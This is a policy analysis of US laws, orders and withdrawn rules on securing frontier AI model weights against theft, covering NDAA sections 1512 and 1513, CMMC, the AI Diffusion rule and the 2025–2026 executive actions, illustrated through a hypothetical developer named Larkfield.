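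Outside researchers could use the test-bed to examine companies' unreleased models if the companies agreed. The NSA would then share what it had learned as voluntary guidance for the companies. If Larkfield took part, it would want to know whether a full copy of its weights had to leave its data centers.

Section 701 could do more against theft. Within 180 days, the center would have to start a three-year pilot program to share intelligence with AI companies, including intelligence on break-ins and attempts to copy a model's abilities by querying it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the recipients as frontier AI developers, but the bill limits the program to those that serve the military or an intelligence agency. Larkfield could qualify through its Pentagon contract, but the program would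 exclude an equally capable rival with no government customers.

The program may not set "standards, requirements, or best practices" for AI development or deployment. Larkfield might learn from it how a foreign service breaks into data centers, but would need the separate guidance for advice on how strong its defenses should be. Larkfield also couldn't share the intelligence with an outside security firm that wasn't in the same line of government work, unless the NSA agreed.

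The committee approved the bill 14 to 3 in May 2026. In its report, the committee said it had repeatedly heard of a gap in the government's contact with leading AI firms about foreign spying. It directed the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to develop a strategy for briefing AI companies, and did not limit the strategy to contractors.

The House has its own *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9624. The House Intelligence Committee (2026), which approved the bill in July, says it would "codify and expand" the AI Security Center's role. The center has been in statute since 2024, so the expansion matters more than the codification.

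Congress passed the last two intelligence acts as parts of the yearly defense act and may do so again. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defense act, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Section 6601 shows how much can change between a committee's bill and the final law, so a developer should read the enacted text before planning around the pilot program or the test-bed.

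## Security requirements for AI developers with Pentagon contracts

Section 1513 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys and to make its suppliers follow them. It became law on 18 December 2025, together with section 6601, which imposes duties only on the NSA. Of the federal laws in force, section 1513 comes closest to setting graded protection levels for model weights, but the Pentagon still has to write the levels and does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026.

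### What the framework must cover

The law calls these requirements a framework. According to the text of *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, the framework applies to any AI system that the Pentagon acquires and to the components used to develop and deploy it. The definition includes model weights, source code, data and the details of methods and algorithms, so the framework could protect the know-how behind Larkfield's model as well as its weights.

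Subsection (a)(2) lists the risks to cover, including theft, tampering, compromised suppliers and poisoned data. It also includes insider threats, but only from the Pentagon's own workforce. The Pentagon could treat a Larkfield engineer selling the weights as a theft risk, but nothing on the list requires it to say how developers should vet their staff.

Subsection (a)(3) requires security proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk of the technology "being stolen or tampered with". NIST's baselines also scale security to potential harm. A model that finds unknown flaws in software would need far more protection from theft than a program that predicts when trucks need new brakes.

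The Pentagon must also use existing material, such as NIST's SP 800 series, as far as it can. Under the law, the framework should extend the Pentagon's own schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC).

### The "Security levels" clause

Subsection (a)(5), on "extreme security risks", requires the framework to prioritize the most capable AI systems, those that attackers may want most. Under "Security levels", the framework must set contractor requirements designed to counter those attackers. The strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems".

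The law refers to the strictest requirements, which implies at least two tiers. It doesn't specify how many there should be, what the lower ones contain, or which models belong in the top one. The Pentagon could write five levels like RAND's, or one general list with a stricter supplement.

The law is just as vague about the attacker. One heading refers to "highly capable cyber threat actors", but the sentence below it applies "highly capable" to the AI systems and describes the attackers only as interested in those systems. That description fits a crime syndicate seeking a ransom from Larkfield as well as it fits an intelligence service. But the law also directs the Pentagon to set its priorities using risk assessments and threat reporting, so the Pentagon could describe the attackers much more precisely than Congress did.

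National security systems are an uneven benchmark because they range from unclassified systems that a military mission depends on to networks that carry the most secret intelligence. The top tier would resemble RAND's SL5 if the Pentagon modeled it on the most secret networks, but it would demand far less if modeled on the unclassified systems. The comparison also fits some of Larkfield's machines poorly, because they answer questions from millions of members of the public and few national security systems do.

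Under the law, the additional requirements should suit all Pentagon software where feasible, but they may include parts specific to highly capable AI. A yearly cap on outgoing data, set as a percentage of the size of the weights, would have to be one of these optional parts, because ordinary software such as a payroll system has no weights.

### Who must comply, and the cost of slowing AI

The Pentagon must add the framework to the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), its addition to the federal purchasing rules, or take similar action. The resulting rules would bind any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI under a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon, including cloud providers that store model weights.

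The definition does not mention subcontractors. Suppose the Pentagon got Larkfield's model only through a military contractor that runs it on its own servers. The contractor would be a covered entity, but Larkfield might not be. The Pentagon could close this gap with a clause that contractors must pass on to their suppliers. In *AI Supply Chain and Security*, the law firm Freshfields expects the new requirements to extend deep into the supply chain, as CMMC's do.

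A developer without Pentagon business, such as Ashdown, would not have to meet the requirements even if its model were as capable as Larkfield's. Larkfield could also avoid them by giving up its contract. The Pentagon therefore can't demand security that costs a developer more than its military business is worth, unless the developer has other reasons to keep that business.

*CMMC for AI?* (2026), by another law firm, Crowell & Moring, suggests that the rules may become de facto standards beyond the national security sector. This is plausible for measures that are easier to apply to a whole company than to one part of it, such as phishing-resistant logins. It is less likely for an isolated network, which Larkfield would probably build only where the contract required one.

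Congress also told the Pentagon to keep the rules narrow and to weigh their benefits against the resulting slowdown in AI development and deployment. It did not say how much weight each side should get. As an example with invented figures, suppose that a foreign rival is 12 months behind Larkfield and would catch up at once by stealing its model, and that a security measure cuts the chance of theft over the next year from 10 percent to 2 percent. That 8-point reduction saves, on average, 8 percent of the 12-month lead, or about one month. On this reasoning, the Pentagon should accept the measure if it delays Larkfield by two weeks and reject it if it delays Larkfield by three months. The calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, such as attacks on hospitals or weapons programs. The Pentagon may count that harm as a national security risk, and it could easily outweigh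 the loss of the lead.

The Pentagon must seek to work with industry and academia on the framework, so developers will have a say in these judgments. The Senate's version of the defense act had a separate section creating a public-private partnership to protect highly capable AI systems, according to GovWin's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Section 1513 instead lets the Pentagon consult through a new or existing partnership.

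### CMMC, the scheme Congress wants extended

CMMC is the Pentagon's tiered scheme for checking contractors' security. It began after the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that companies were not consistently applying security requirements already in their contracts, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the auditors who work for Congress. CMMC mostly adds checks to existing requirements. It protects two kinds of information:

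- **Federal contract information** is nonpublic information that the government provides, or that a company generates for it, under a contract.
- **Controlled unclassified information (CUI)** is more sensitive. The government, or somebody acting for it, creates or holds the information, and a law, regulation or policy requires or allows agencies to restrict its handling.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who was to assess | Since July 2026 |
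|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company, every year | No change |
| 2 | CUI | 110, from NIST SP 800-171 | The company or, for defense-related CUI, an accredited outside firm, every three years | The company, every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | The same 110, plus 24 from NIST SP 800-172 | The Pentagon's own assessment center, every three years | Suspended |

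The Pentagon office that needs the product chooses the CMMC level based on the sensitivity of the information. This rule is about documents and data rather than AI models, so a frontier model and a parts catalog could both be at Level 2.

Level 2 uses Revision 2 of SP 800-171, which is only one of the measures RAND recommends for SL3, the level meant to protect against crime syndicates and insiders. A developer can also hold conditional Level 2 status with some requirements unmet, as long as it meets them within 180 days.

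SP 800-172, the source of Level 3's extra requirements, is meant to counter advanced persistent threats. The CMMC rule, in eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), defines these threats without stating any limit on their staff, budget or time. The term covers the leading state groups in RAND's OC4 and OC5, and perhaps a patient crime syndicate in OC3.

The Pentagon selected 24 of the 35 requirements in the 2021 edition of SP 800-172. NIST does not expect an agency to select every requirement, as Pillitteri and Ross (2026) explain in the new edition, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*. NIST finished that edition on 13 May 2026, but the Pentagon had not yet adopted it for CMMC, according to *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026).

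Two of the Level 3 requirements quoted in McDermott's *CMMC Level 3* (2024) would help protect weights. A company must block access to its systems from any equipment or other resource that it does not own, provide or issue, so a Larkfield engineer could not connect a personal laptop. It must also use secure transfer tools to control the flow of information between security domains (zones with different security rules). This second requirement does not limit how much information may flow, so Larkfield could comply and still leave a fast connection that a thief could use.

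### The July 2026 suspension

The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four yearly phases. Phase I, which relies mainly on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. Phase II would have brought in outside assessments for Level 2 a year later, along with the option of requiring Level 3. On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended Phase II and all later milestones, as it announced in Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). (The Pentagon now calls itself the Department of War, though its statutory name has not changed.)

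Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that a companion memo told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside Level 2 assessments and government Level 3 assessments from solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change. The Department of War's CMMC page now lists only Level 1 and Level 2 self-assessments.

Despite the suspension, a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, still requires contractors to safeguard covered defense information, and the Pentagon still enforces SP 800-171 through self-assessments and some assessments of its own. A company that exaggerates its assessment score also takes a legal risk. Byte Back warns that the scores could become evidence in investigations under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies for defrauding the government.

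Pentagon officials gave two main reasons for the suspension. They said the costs were driving small companies out of defense work, and the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline, according to the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026). GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors.

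Neither reason applies well to frontier developers. In 2021 the Pentagon estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. Meeting the requirements costs extra, but even the most expensive assessment costs very little compared with training a frontier model. There are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with about 200,000 companies in the defense industry. The Pentagon could spare small suppliers from assessment and still send assessors to Larkfield.

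A task force had 60 days to review the program. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half of the respondents supported the pause. Davies said CMMC should become more dynamic and rely less on point-in-time assessments. The framework under Section 1513 must likewise cover continuous monitoring and evaluate commercial tools for it. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October.

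The loss of Level 3 matters most for section 1513, because Level 3 was the only CMMC level aimed at advanced persistent threats and the obvious starting point for a top tier. The Pentagon could still build that tier directly on SP 800-172, since the law calls for extending existing schemes only as far as feasible. The Pentagon would then need another way to check that developers comply.

### Section 1512 and the deadlines of 2026

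The preceding section of the act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), deals with the Pentagon's own use of AI. It gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI systems and of models used in national defense. The policy must cover threats such as tampering, supply chain attacks and model extraction, as well as standards for testing and auditing. Unlike section 1513, section 1512 does not require the Pentagon to change its contract rules.

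The instruction to extend existing cybersecurity frameworks is in section 1513 of the enacted text, although Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the section 1512 policy as that extension.

The two sections set three deadlines in 2026:

| Deadline | Document | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June | Policy under section 1512 | The Pentagon's own staff |
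| 16 June | Status update under section 1513 | The congressional defense committees |
| 31 August | Report under section 1512 | The House and Senate Armed Services Committees |

The August report must assess the Pentagon's current practices, identify gaps in its defenses against AI-specific threats, and examine the risks of authorized and unauthorized AI software, including foreign models. It must also state whether the Pentagon needs more legal authority or money. That last item may be the most useful to a congressional aide because it would show whether the Pentagon thinks it can carry out its AI security policy with its existing powers.

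Neither section requires the Pentagon to publish the update or the report. The June update does not seem to be public, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon delivered either document on time. There also seems to be no public draft of the framework or of a contract clause, but the Pentagon has no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. CMMC is a discouraging precedent. Congress ordered its creation in December 2019, and the contract rule took effect almost six years later. At the same pace, section 1513's requirements would first appear in developers' contracts in late 2031. The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 deals separately with AI contract terms.

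The six questions give these results:

| Question | Section 1512 | Section 1513 | CMMC since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights | Partial: "models" and model extraction | Yes | Partial: only if they count as protected information or share a system with it |
| 2. Scope | Partial: AI used in national defense | Partial: AI the Pentagon acquires, with priority for the "most highly capable" | No: the type of information decides |
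| 3. Attacker | No: it lists techniques | Partial: those most interested in the best systems | No: the level that addressed one is suspended |
| 4. Levels | No | Partial: a top tier, with the rest left to the Pentagon | Yes, by sensitivity of information |
| 5. Compliance | No: left to the policy | No: left to the framework | Partial: mostly self-assessment |
| 6. Binds | Partial: only the Pentagon | Partial: the Pentagon now, contractors after a contract rule | Contractors and subcontractors that handle the information |

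### Which of Larkfield's weights are covered

Suppose Larkfield has three data centers, each with a full copy of the weights. One does Larkfield's Pentagon work, receives CUI from military users, and is isolated from the other two. Larkfield is also training a successor model that it has not released or offered to the Pentagon.

| Weights | CMMC | Section 1513, once in contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in the Pentagon center | Yes, because it shares a system with CUI | Yes |
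| Copy in the training center | No | Probably |
| Copy in the commercial center | No | Arguable |
| Successor model | No | Probably not |

CMMC applies to systems that handle protected information, and to systems that help secure CUI systems or are not isolated from them. Larkfield developed its model with its own money and data, so the weights would not normally count as CUI. They get CMMC protection in the Pentagon center only because the center also handles protected information. A version that Larkfield trained on controlled military data might itself be CUI.

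CMMC does not apply to Pentagon purchases that consist only of commercial off-the-shelf items, or to federal systems that a contractor runs for the government. It also covers only unclassified systems, so other rules would apply if Larkfield's Pentagon work were classified.

Section 1513 could reach much further. It covers the weights of an acquired system without specifying where they are stored, and all three centers hold identical weights. Larkfield could reply that the framework's stated purpose is to reduce risks to the Pentagon from using AI, and that the rules must fit the specific systems and tasks in its contract. That argument is weakest for the training center, since the definition includes components involved in developing the system. It is stronger for the commercial center, especially if the Pentagon uses a version with somewhat different weights. The broader reading fits the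 text better, but the wording of the contract clause will determine which reading applies. A contracting officer who wants the broader one should write "all copies of the weights, wherever stored".

The law leaves a bigger gap for the successor, because it covers systems "acquired by" the Pentagon and the Pentagon has not acquired this one. Any code and methods the successor shares with the current model would be covered, but its new weights probably would not be. They might be covered sooner if the Pentagon were paying for the successor's development, or if Larkfield had already promised access to it in its contract. Otherwise, the strictest rules could apply only to the current model while a foreign intelligence service targeted the successor. If both models were on the same machines in the training center, any protection required for the current weights would also protect the successor,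 but Larkfield could lawfully move the successor elsewhere.

Section 1533 of the act might also help. It sets up a team to develop a framework for assessing AI models that the Pentagon is considering. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) says the framework must include security requirements and is due by June 2027. Before agreeing to buy the successor, the Pentagon could use the framework to ask how Larkfield had protected it, but by then thieves might have had months to steal the weights.

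## Withdrawn rules on reporting and exporting model weights, 2023 to 2025

Section 1513 would probably not cover Larkfield's unreleased successor model, and it does not apply to companies without a Pentagon contract. The Biden administration had tried two measures that could cover both. It required developers to report how they protected their weights, and it tried to make good security a condition of storing weights abroad. The Trump administration withdrew both measures, along with an order on data centers and a memorandum on foreign spying. They are now useful mainly as precedents for drafting new rules.

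### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, dual-use foundation models. Companies had to report who owned and possessed the model weights and which physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. They also had to report their training plans, how they protected the training process against "sophisticated threats", and the results of safety tests.

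Until Commerce defined its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data, so Larkfield's trillion-parameter model would cross the main threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Owners also had to report very large computing clusters. A cluster at the reporting limit of 10^20 operations a second would need at least 12 days to train a model at the main threshold.

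A developer can apply this test before training starts, which is impossible with a phrase like "advanced AI". But the threshold becomes outdated quickly as algorithms improve. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months. At that pace, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with an eighth of the computing, and would not have to report anything. The order required Commerce to update the conditions regularly for this reason.

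### Commerce's plan for quarterly reports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that controls exports, sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system, which it set out in the Federal Register (2024):

1. Each quarter, a company would notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any very large cluster, that it planned for the next six months.
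2. BIS would send questions, including some on the protection of weights.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven days for any follow-up questions.
4. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this for seven quarters and could then stop.

Larkfield would therefore have reported its successor model before training it. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that the reports would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

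Omaar (2024) questioned the use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. BIS itself called the information developers would report "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. A government file describing how every frontier developer guards its weights would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service, so a new reporting law should specify how the agency must protect the reports.

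### A duty to report security is not a duty to have it

Neither the order nor the proposal set a minimum for the security measures that a company reported. If Larkfield had told BIS that 2,000 employees could copy its weights and that nothing limited outgoing data, it would still have complied fully with the reporting duty.

Reports could still have been useful. If officials had learned, for example, that only two of ten developers limited outgoing data, they could have warned the others or asked Congress for a rule. A reporting requirement also avoids the disagreements about which security measures work, since the government doesn't have to choose any. But BIS would have kept the answers confidential, so customers and investors could not have used them to pressure a careless developer.

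The legal basis for the reports was the Defense Production Act, which is meant to ensure that American industry can support national defense. One provision lets the president demand information from companies, including for studies of what the industrial base can do. BIS argued that military suppliers would need dual-use models and that the government had to know which were secure enough to use. The provision only authorizes gathering information, so minimum security standards would need another legal basis. Congress also has to renew much of the act periodically, so anyone planning to use the provision again would need to check that it is in force.

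President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through Executive Order 14148, whose title refers to "Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (Congressional Research Service). An order three days later described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. Neither order dealt specifically with reports on weights, and BIS's estimate of the hours involved suggests those reports were a small burden. The quarterly reporting system never became final. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal in November 2024, two months before the revocation.

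### The export control on weights

In its last week, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule (BIS, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). Most of the rule covered advanced chips, but it also created the first US export classification for model weights, ECCN 4E091. BIS chose to control weights partly because training new ones takes thousands of advanced chips, whereas a thief can often find or reconstruct a model's architecture.

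The classification covered unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless training took less computing than would be needed to match the best published model. If matching that model took 3×10^26 operations, for instance, an unpublished model trained with 2×10^26 would need no license. The threshold could therefore rise without a new rule. Because it was based on computing rather than measured ability, a small but unusually capable model could fall outside it.

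Exporting covered weights required a license, which BIS would normally refuse except for 18 listed US partners, such as Japan and the United Kingdom. Under an exception, companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country could store weights in data centers that met certain security conditions. These data centers could be in most of the world, but not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Customers abroad could still query a model over the internet without a license.

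Larkfield could therefore have opened a secure data center in Brazil, but a Brazilian company that wanted to host the same weights would probably have been turned down. If Larkfield's three existing centers are all in the United States, though, the export control would not have set any security conditions for the copies there.

### Security conditions for data centers

The conditions were in a supplement to the export regulations. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* reproduces the supplement as it stood in August 2026. Three of the supplement's paragraphs applied to data centers that stored weights under the exception and to those of "validated end users", companies that BIS approved in advance to receive large numbers of chips.

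| Subject | Main requirements | Standards that became compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| General security | The high baseline for federal cloud services plus nine more controls, with a yearly outside attestation | NIST SP 800-53, FedRAMP High |
| Sensitivity of weights | A high rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability | FIPS 199 |
| Buildings | No windows in server areas; constant guard patrols, or intrusion detection with a 15-minute response | Parts of a Pentagon construction standard |
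| AI systems | All the best practices in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | The NSA's 2024 sheet and related CISA goals |
| Access to weights | Dedicated devices, and a monitored output limit on every interface | None |
| Staff | Vetting and a program against insider threats | CISA's insider threat guide |

FedRAMP is the federal program for approving cloud services. The rule made the NSA's sheet compulsory by citing it but did not make its recommendations more specific, so an operator could still have skipped protections that the sheet recommends only "as feasible".

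The output limits required the operator to determine the output rate that legitimate use needed for every interface with direct or indirect access to the weights, and to prevent output from exceeding that rate. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the interface had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed API.

For Larkfield's 2 terabytes, the six-month test is about 1 megabit a second, so an interface limited to 0.9 megabits a second would not need the narrow API. Because the operator had to assess each interface separately, ten such interfaces could all pass and together send out a full copy in about three weeks. RAND's SL4 benchmark avoids this problem by setting one limit for all outgoing connections, which for Larkfield is about 25 kilobits a second. The supplement did not state whether the six months referred to the full weights or to a compressed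 copy.

The conditions did not become stricter for more capable models. A model just above the threshold would have had the same protection as one trained with a hundred times as much computation. The conditions did not vary by attacker either. Operators had to assess an adversary's "capabilities, intentions, and opportunity", but could choose which adversaries to consider. The staff rules were more specific. Operators were supposed to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an arms-embargoed country. This could keep out some spies, but would not stop those services from recruiting existing employees.

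The locations of a data center and its owner's headquarters determined whether a company needed a license and how BIS would review its application. Considering location makes sense for an export rule because some governments are more likely than others to seize or divert a model. But a leading state hacking group can attack a computer in a friendly country remotely.

### From non-enforcement to formal rescission

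On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reported. BIS also said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime. The security conditions for weights had a later compliance date, 15 January 2026, so BIS never enforced them against any data center.

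BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation and undermined relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status", according to Kharon, a research company. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes a BIS statement that also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". These objections mainly concern the worldwide licensing system and its country tiers. BIS could have addressed them while keeping security conditions for weights, for example by applying the same conditions in every country where it allowed storage.

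Some lawyers objected to how BIS withdrew the rule. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* compared the decision to discarding a working toaster before buying a new one. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) reported that Felice Laird, a former Commerce official, said she would advise companies to comply with the rules as published. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warned that a later administration could start enforcing the rules.

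GAO examined the announcement at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, but that the instruction not to enforce was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, and BIS had not done so.

BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal rescission came on 19 November 2026, as part of a rule on remote access to advanced chips. That rule removed most of the AI Diffusion rule, including ECCN 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) gives the Federal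 Register citation.

The new rule kept some provisions on chips. It is unclear whether the rule also deleted the supplement with the security conditions, so a compliance officer should check the current regulations. Even if the supplement is still there, its storage and output limits for weights refer to ECCN 4E091, which no longer exists. Other export restrictions, such as those on embargoed countries, can still apply to weights.

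### Memorandum 25 and Executive Order 14141

National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed on 24 October 2024, made it US policy to protect developers' intellectual property and infrastructure from foreign intelligence threats, and to help developers where necessary. Officials had 90 days to review whether intelligence priorities adequately covered these threats. The Director of National Intelligence had 180 days to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and the most plausible ways for foreign actors to compromise them. The memorandum gave developers no security duties, and President Trump later rescinded it through NSPM-11.

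Its definition of "critical technical artifacts" is worth reusing. The term meant information that would substantially lower the cost of recreating or using a model's capabilities, and it included weights and, in some cases, training data and code. A rule with this definition could protect some of Larkfield's research as well as its weights.

Executive Order 14141, of 14 January 2025, directed the Pentagon and the Energy Department each to find at least three federal sites that companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. Applicants had to propose security measures. The leases were to require compliance with technical standards and guidelines on cyber, supply-chain and physical security, including for model weights that companies developed, used or stored on the site. Like a Pentagon contract, a lease would have bound only companies that chose to sign one, but it could have covered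 every model on the site, including a successor that the government had no plans to buy.

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 through an order meant to speed up permits for data centers. The new order also offered federal land but dropped the earlier terms on weights without giving a specific reason. A critic could object that the government, as landlord, gave up an easy way to require security without a new statute. In the order's defense, extra conditions might have sent developers to private land, where no such terms would apply.

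### The six questions

The answers describe each document as it stood before its withdrawal.

| Question | Order 14110 and the reporting proposal | AI Diffusion rule | Memorandum 25 | Order 14141 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, as critical technical artifacts | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Yes: 10^26 operations | Yes: 10^26 operations, with exclusions | Partial: the US AI industry in general | Partial: frontier data centers on federal land |
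| 3. Attacker | Partial: "sophisticated threats", for training only | Partial: the operator's own analysis, plus staff rules on certain countries | Partial: foreign intelligence services | No: left to the standards |
| 4. Levels | No | No: one set of conditions for covered weights | No | No |
| 5. Compliance | Partial: the company's own reports | Partial: outside attestation, but only for the NIST controls | No | No: left to the leases |
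| 6. Binds | Developers, through Commerce's survey; the proposal bound nobody | Exporters and data center operators, though BIS did not enforce it | Partial: only agencies | Partial: agencies, and companies that signed leases |

A drafter could combine the first two columns by requiring every developer above a computing threshold to meet security conditions and report on them, wherever it stores its weights. Export law would be a poor basis for this, because it mainly controls what leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals. Congress would probably have to pass a new statute to cover the copies in Larkfield's American data centers.

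## The AI Action Plan and the presidential directives of 2026

The Trump administration's policy relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, whereas Executive Order 14110 made reporting mandatory for frontier developers. The policy consists mainly of the AI Action Plan of July 2025, two presidential directives of June 2026 and an accord that six companies signed in September 2026.

### The Action Plan's security recommendations

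The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is a list of "recommended policy actions", many with a lead agency. It is neither a statute nor an executive order, although AGORA labels it "enacted". An agency can ignore a recommendation without breaking the law, and developers have no duties under the plan. None of the security recommendations has a deadline.

| Recommendation | Lead agencies | Later federal action on the same subject |
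|---|---|---|
| Technical standards for high-security AI data centers | Pentagon, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, NIST | NSPM-11's roadmap for secure computing |
| Work with developers against hackers and insiders | Pentagon, Homeland Security, CAISI, intelligence agencies | NSPM-11's partnerships; the 2026 advisory on distillation |
| AI information-sharing center | Homeland Security | A clearinghouse for software flaws under Order 14409 |
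| Secure-by-design AI | Pentagon, Director of National Intelligence | Section 1512; NSPM-11's baseline practices and test methods |
| Response to AI incidents | NIST, CISA and others | The October 2026 practices on AI agents |

The recommendation on data centers specifies the most capable attackers. The centers must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to OC5, RAND's strongest class. But the plan lists this recommendation under a heading on military and intelligence use and justifies it by the sensitivity of the government's data, so the standards would cover places where agencies run AI on such data. They might apply to Larkfield's Pentagon center if its work there involved intelligence, but not to the training center, which holds the same weights.

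It is unclear whether the agencies have written these standards. NSPM-11, signed more than ten months after the plan, calls for facilities with "appropriate high security requirements" but cites no standard that defines them. The omission is only weak evidence that no standard was ready by June 2026, because a standard for intelligence facilities could be classified. The *SL5 Standard* covers AI data centers and the same class of attacker, but it is a nonprofit's draft and no agency has to use it. A buyer told that a data center "meets the federal AI standard" should ask for the document's title and date.

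The AI Action Plan comes closest to protecting commercial model weights when it recommends that the agencies help "leading American AI developers" protect their innovations from hackers, insider threats and other risks. The developers remain responsible for that protection, and the plan does not specify what help they should get.

The plan also encourages developers to publish weights so that startups, researchers and government offices can run the models themselves, but it leaves the decision to the developer. If the government based security requirements on how dangerous a model is, it would have to revisit that policy. It would make little sense to require one developer to protect a model against a leading state hacking group while letting another publish the weights of an equally dangerous model.

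An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, lets organizations exchange warnings about attacks. The plan's AI-ISAC would serve critical infrastructure such as utilities and hospitals, many of which have little money for security. Larkfield might benefit if a member reported a new way of breaking into AI systems, but protecting frontier weights is not the center's main purpose. Order 14409 does not mention the AI-ISAC. It puts the Treasury in charge of a narrower clearinghouse, which coordinates the search for software flaws, checks them and helps distribute patches. Faster patching would remove some of the flaws a thief could use to reach the weights.

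The plan's "secure-by-design" section addresses malicious inputs to the government's AI, such as poisoned data. It calls for the Pentagon to keep refining its frameworks and toolkits for responsible and generative AI, and for the Director of National Intelligence to publish a standard on AI assurance for intelligence agencies. Following both could help an agency learn whether its AI works reliably, but would not show whether the developer's copy of the weights is secure.

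The plan recommends that NIST help include AI in the standards and best practices of incident response teams. The October 2026 practices on AI agents fit that recommendation well, though NIST may not have written them for that purpose. The plan also suggests changing CISA's response playbooks so that security chiefs consult their organization's chief AI officer. At Larkfield, a similar rule would help responders quickly identify any weights among the files an intruder had reached.

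In its recommendation on building data centers, the plan also calls for an American computing stack free of software and hardware from foreign adversaries. This could block one route to theft on RAND's list, a compromised supplier, but it would not stop an attacker who found a flaw in American equipment.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after a dispute over an earlier draft. Its section on frontier models covers those that are good at hacking. According to the Federal Register text, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director decides, in consultation with other officials, when a model is a "covered frontier model".

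The framework should allow developers to do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model they are still developing is covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners.
3. Help the government choose those partners, who get the model early.

Early access is partly meant to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. A power company, for example, could use a covered model to find flaws in its own systems before criminals had a tool as capable.

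Developers cannot run the classified test themselves, though the agencies may share their assessments. The order does not explain why the test is classified. A plausible reason is that a published test would let a developer train its model to score just below the threshold, and would show foreign governments which hacking skills the NSA considers most dangerous.

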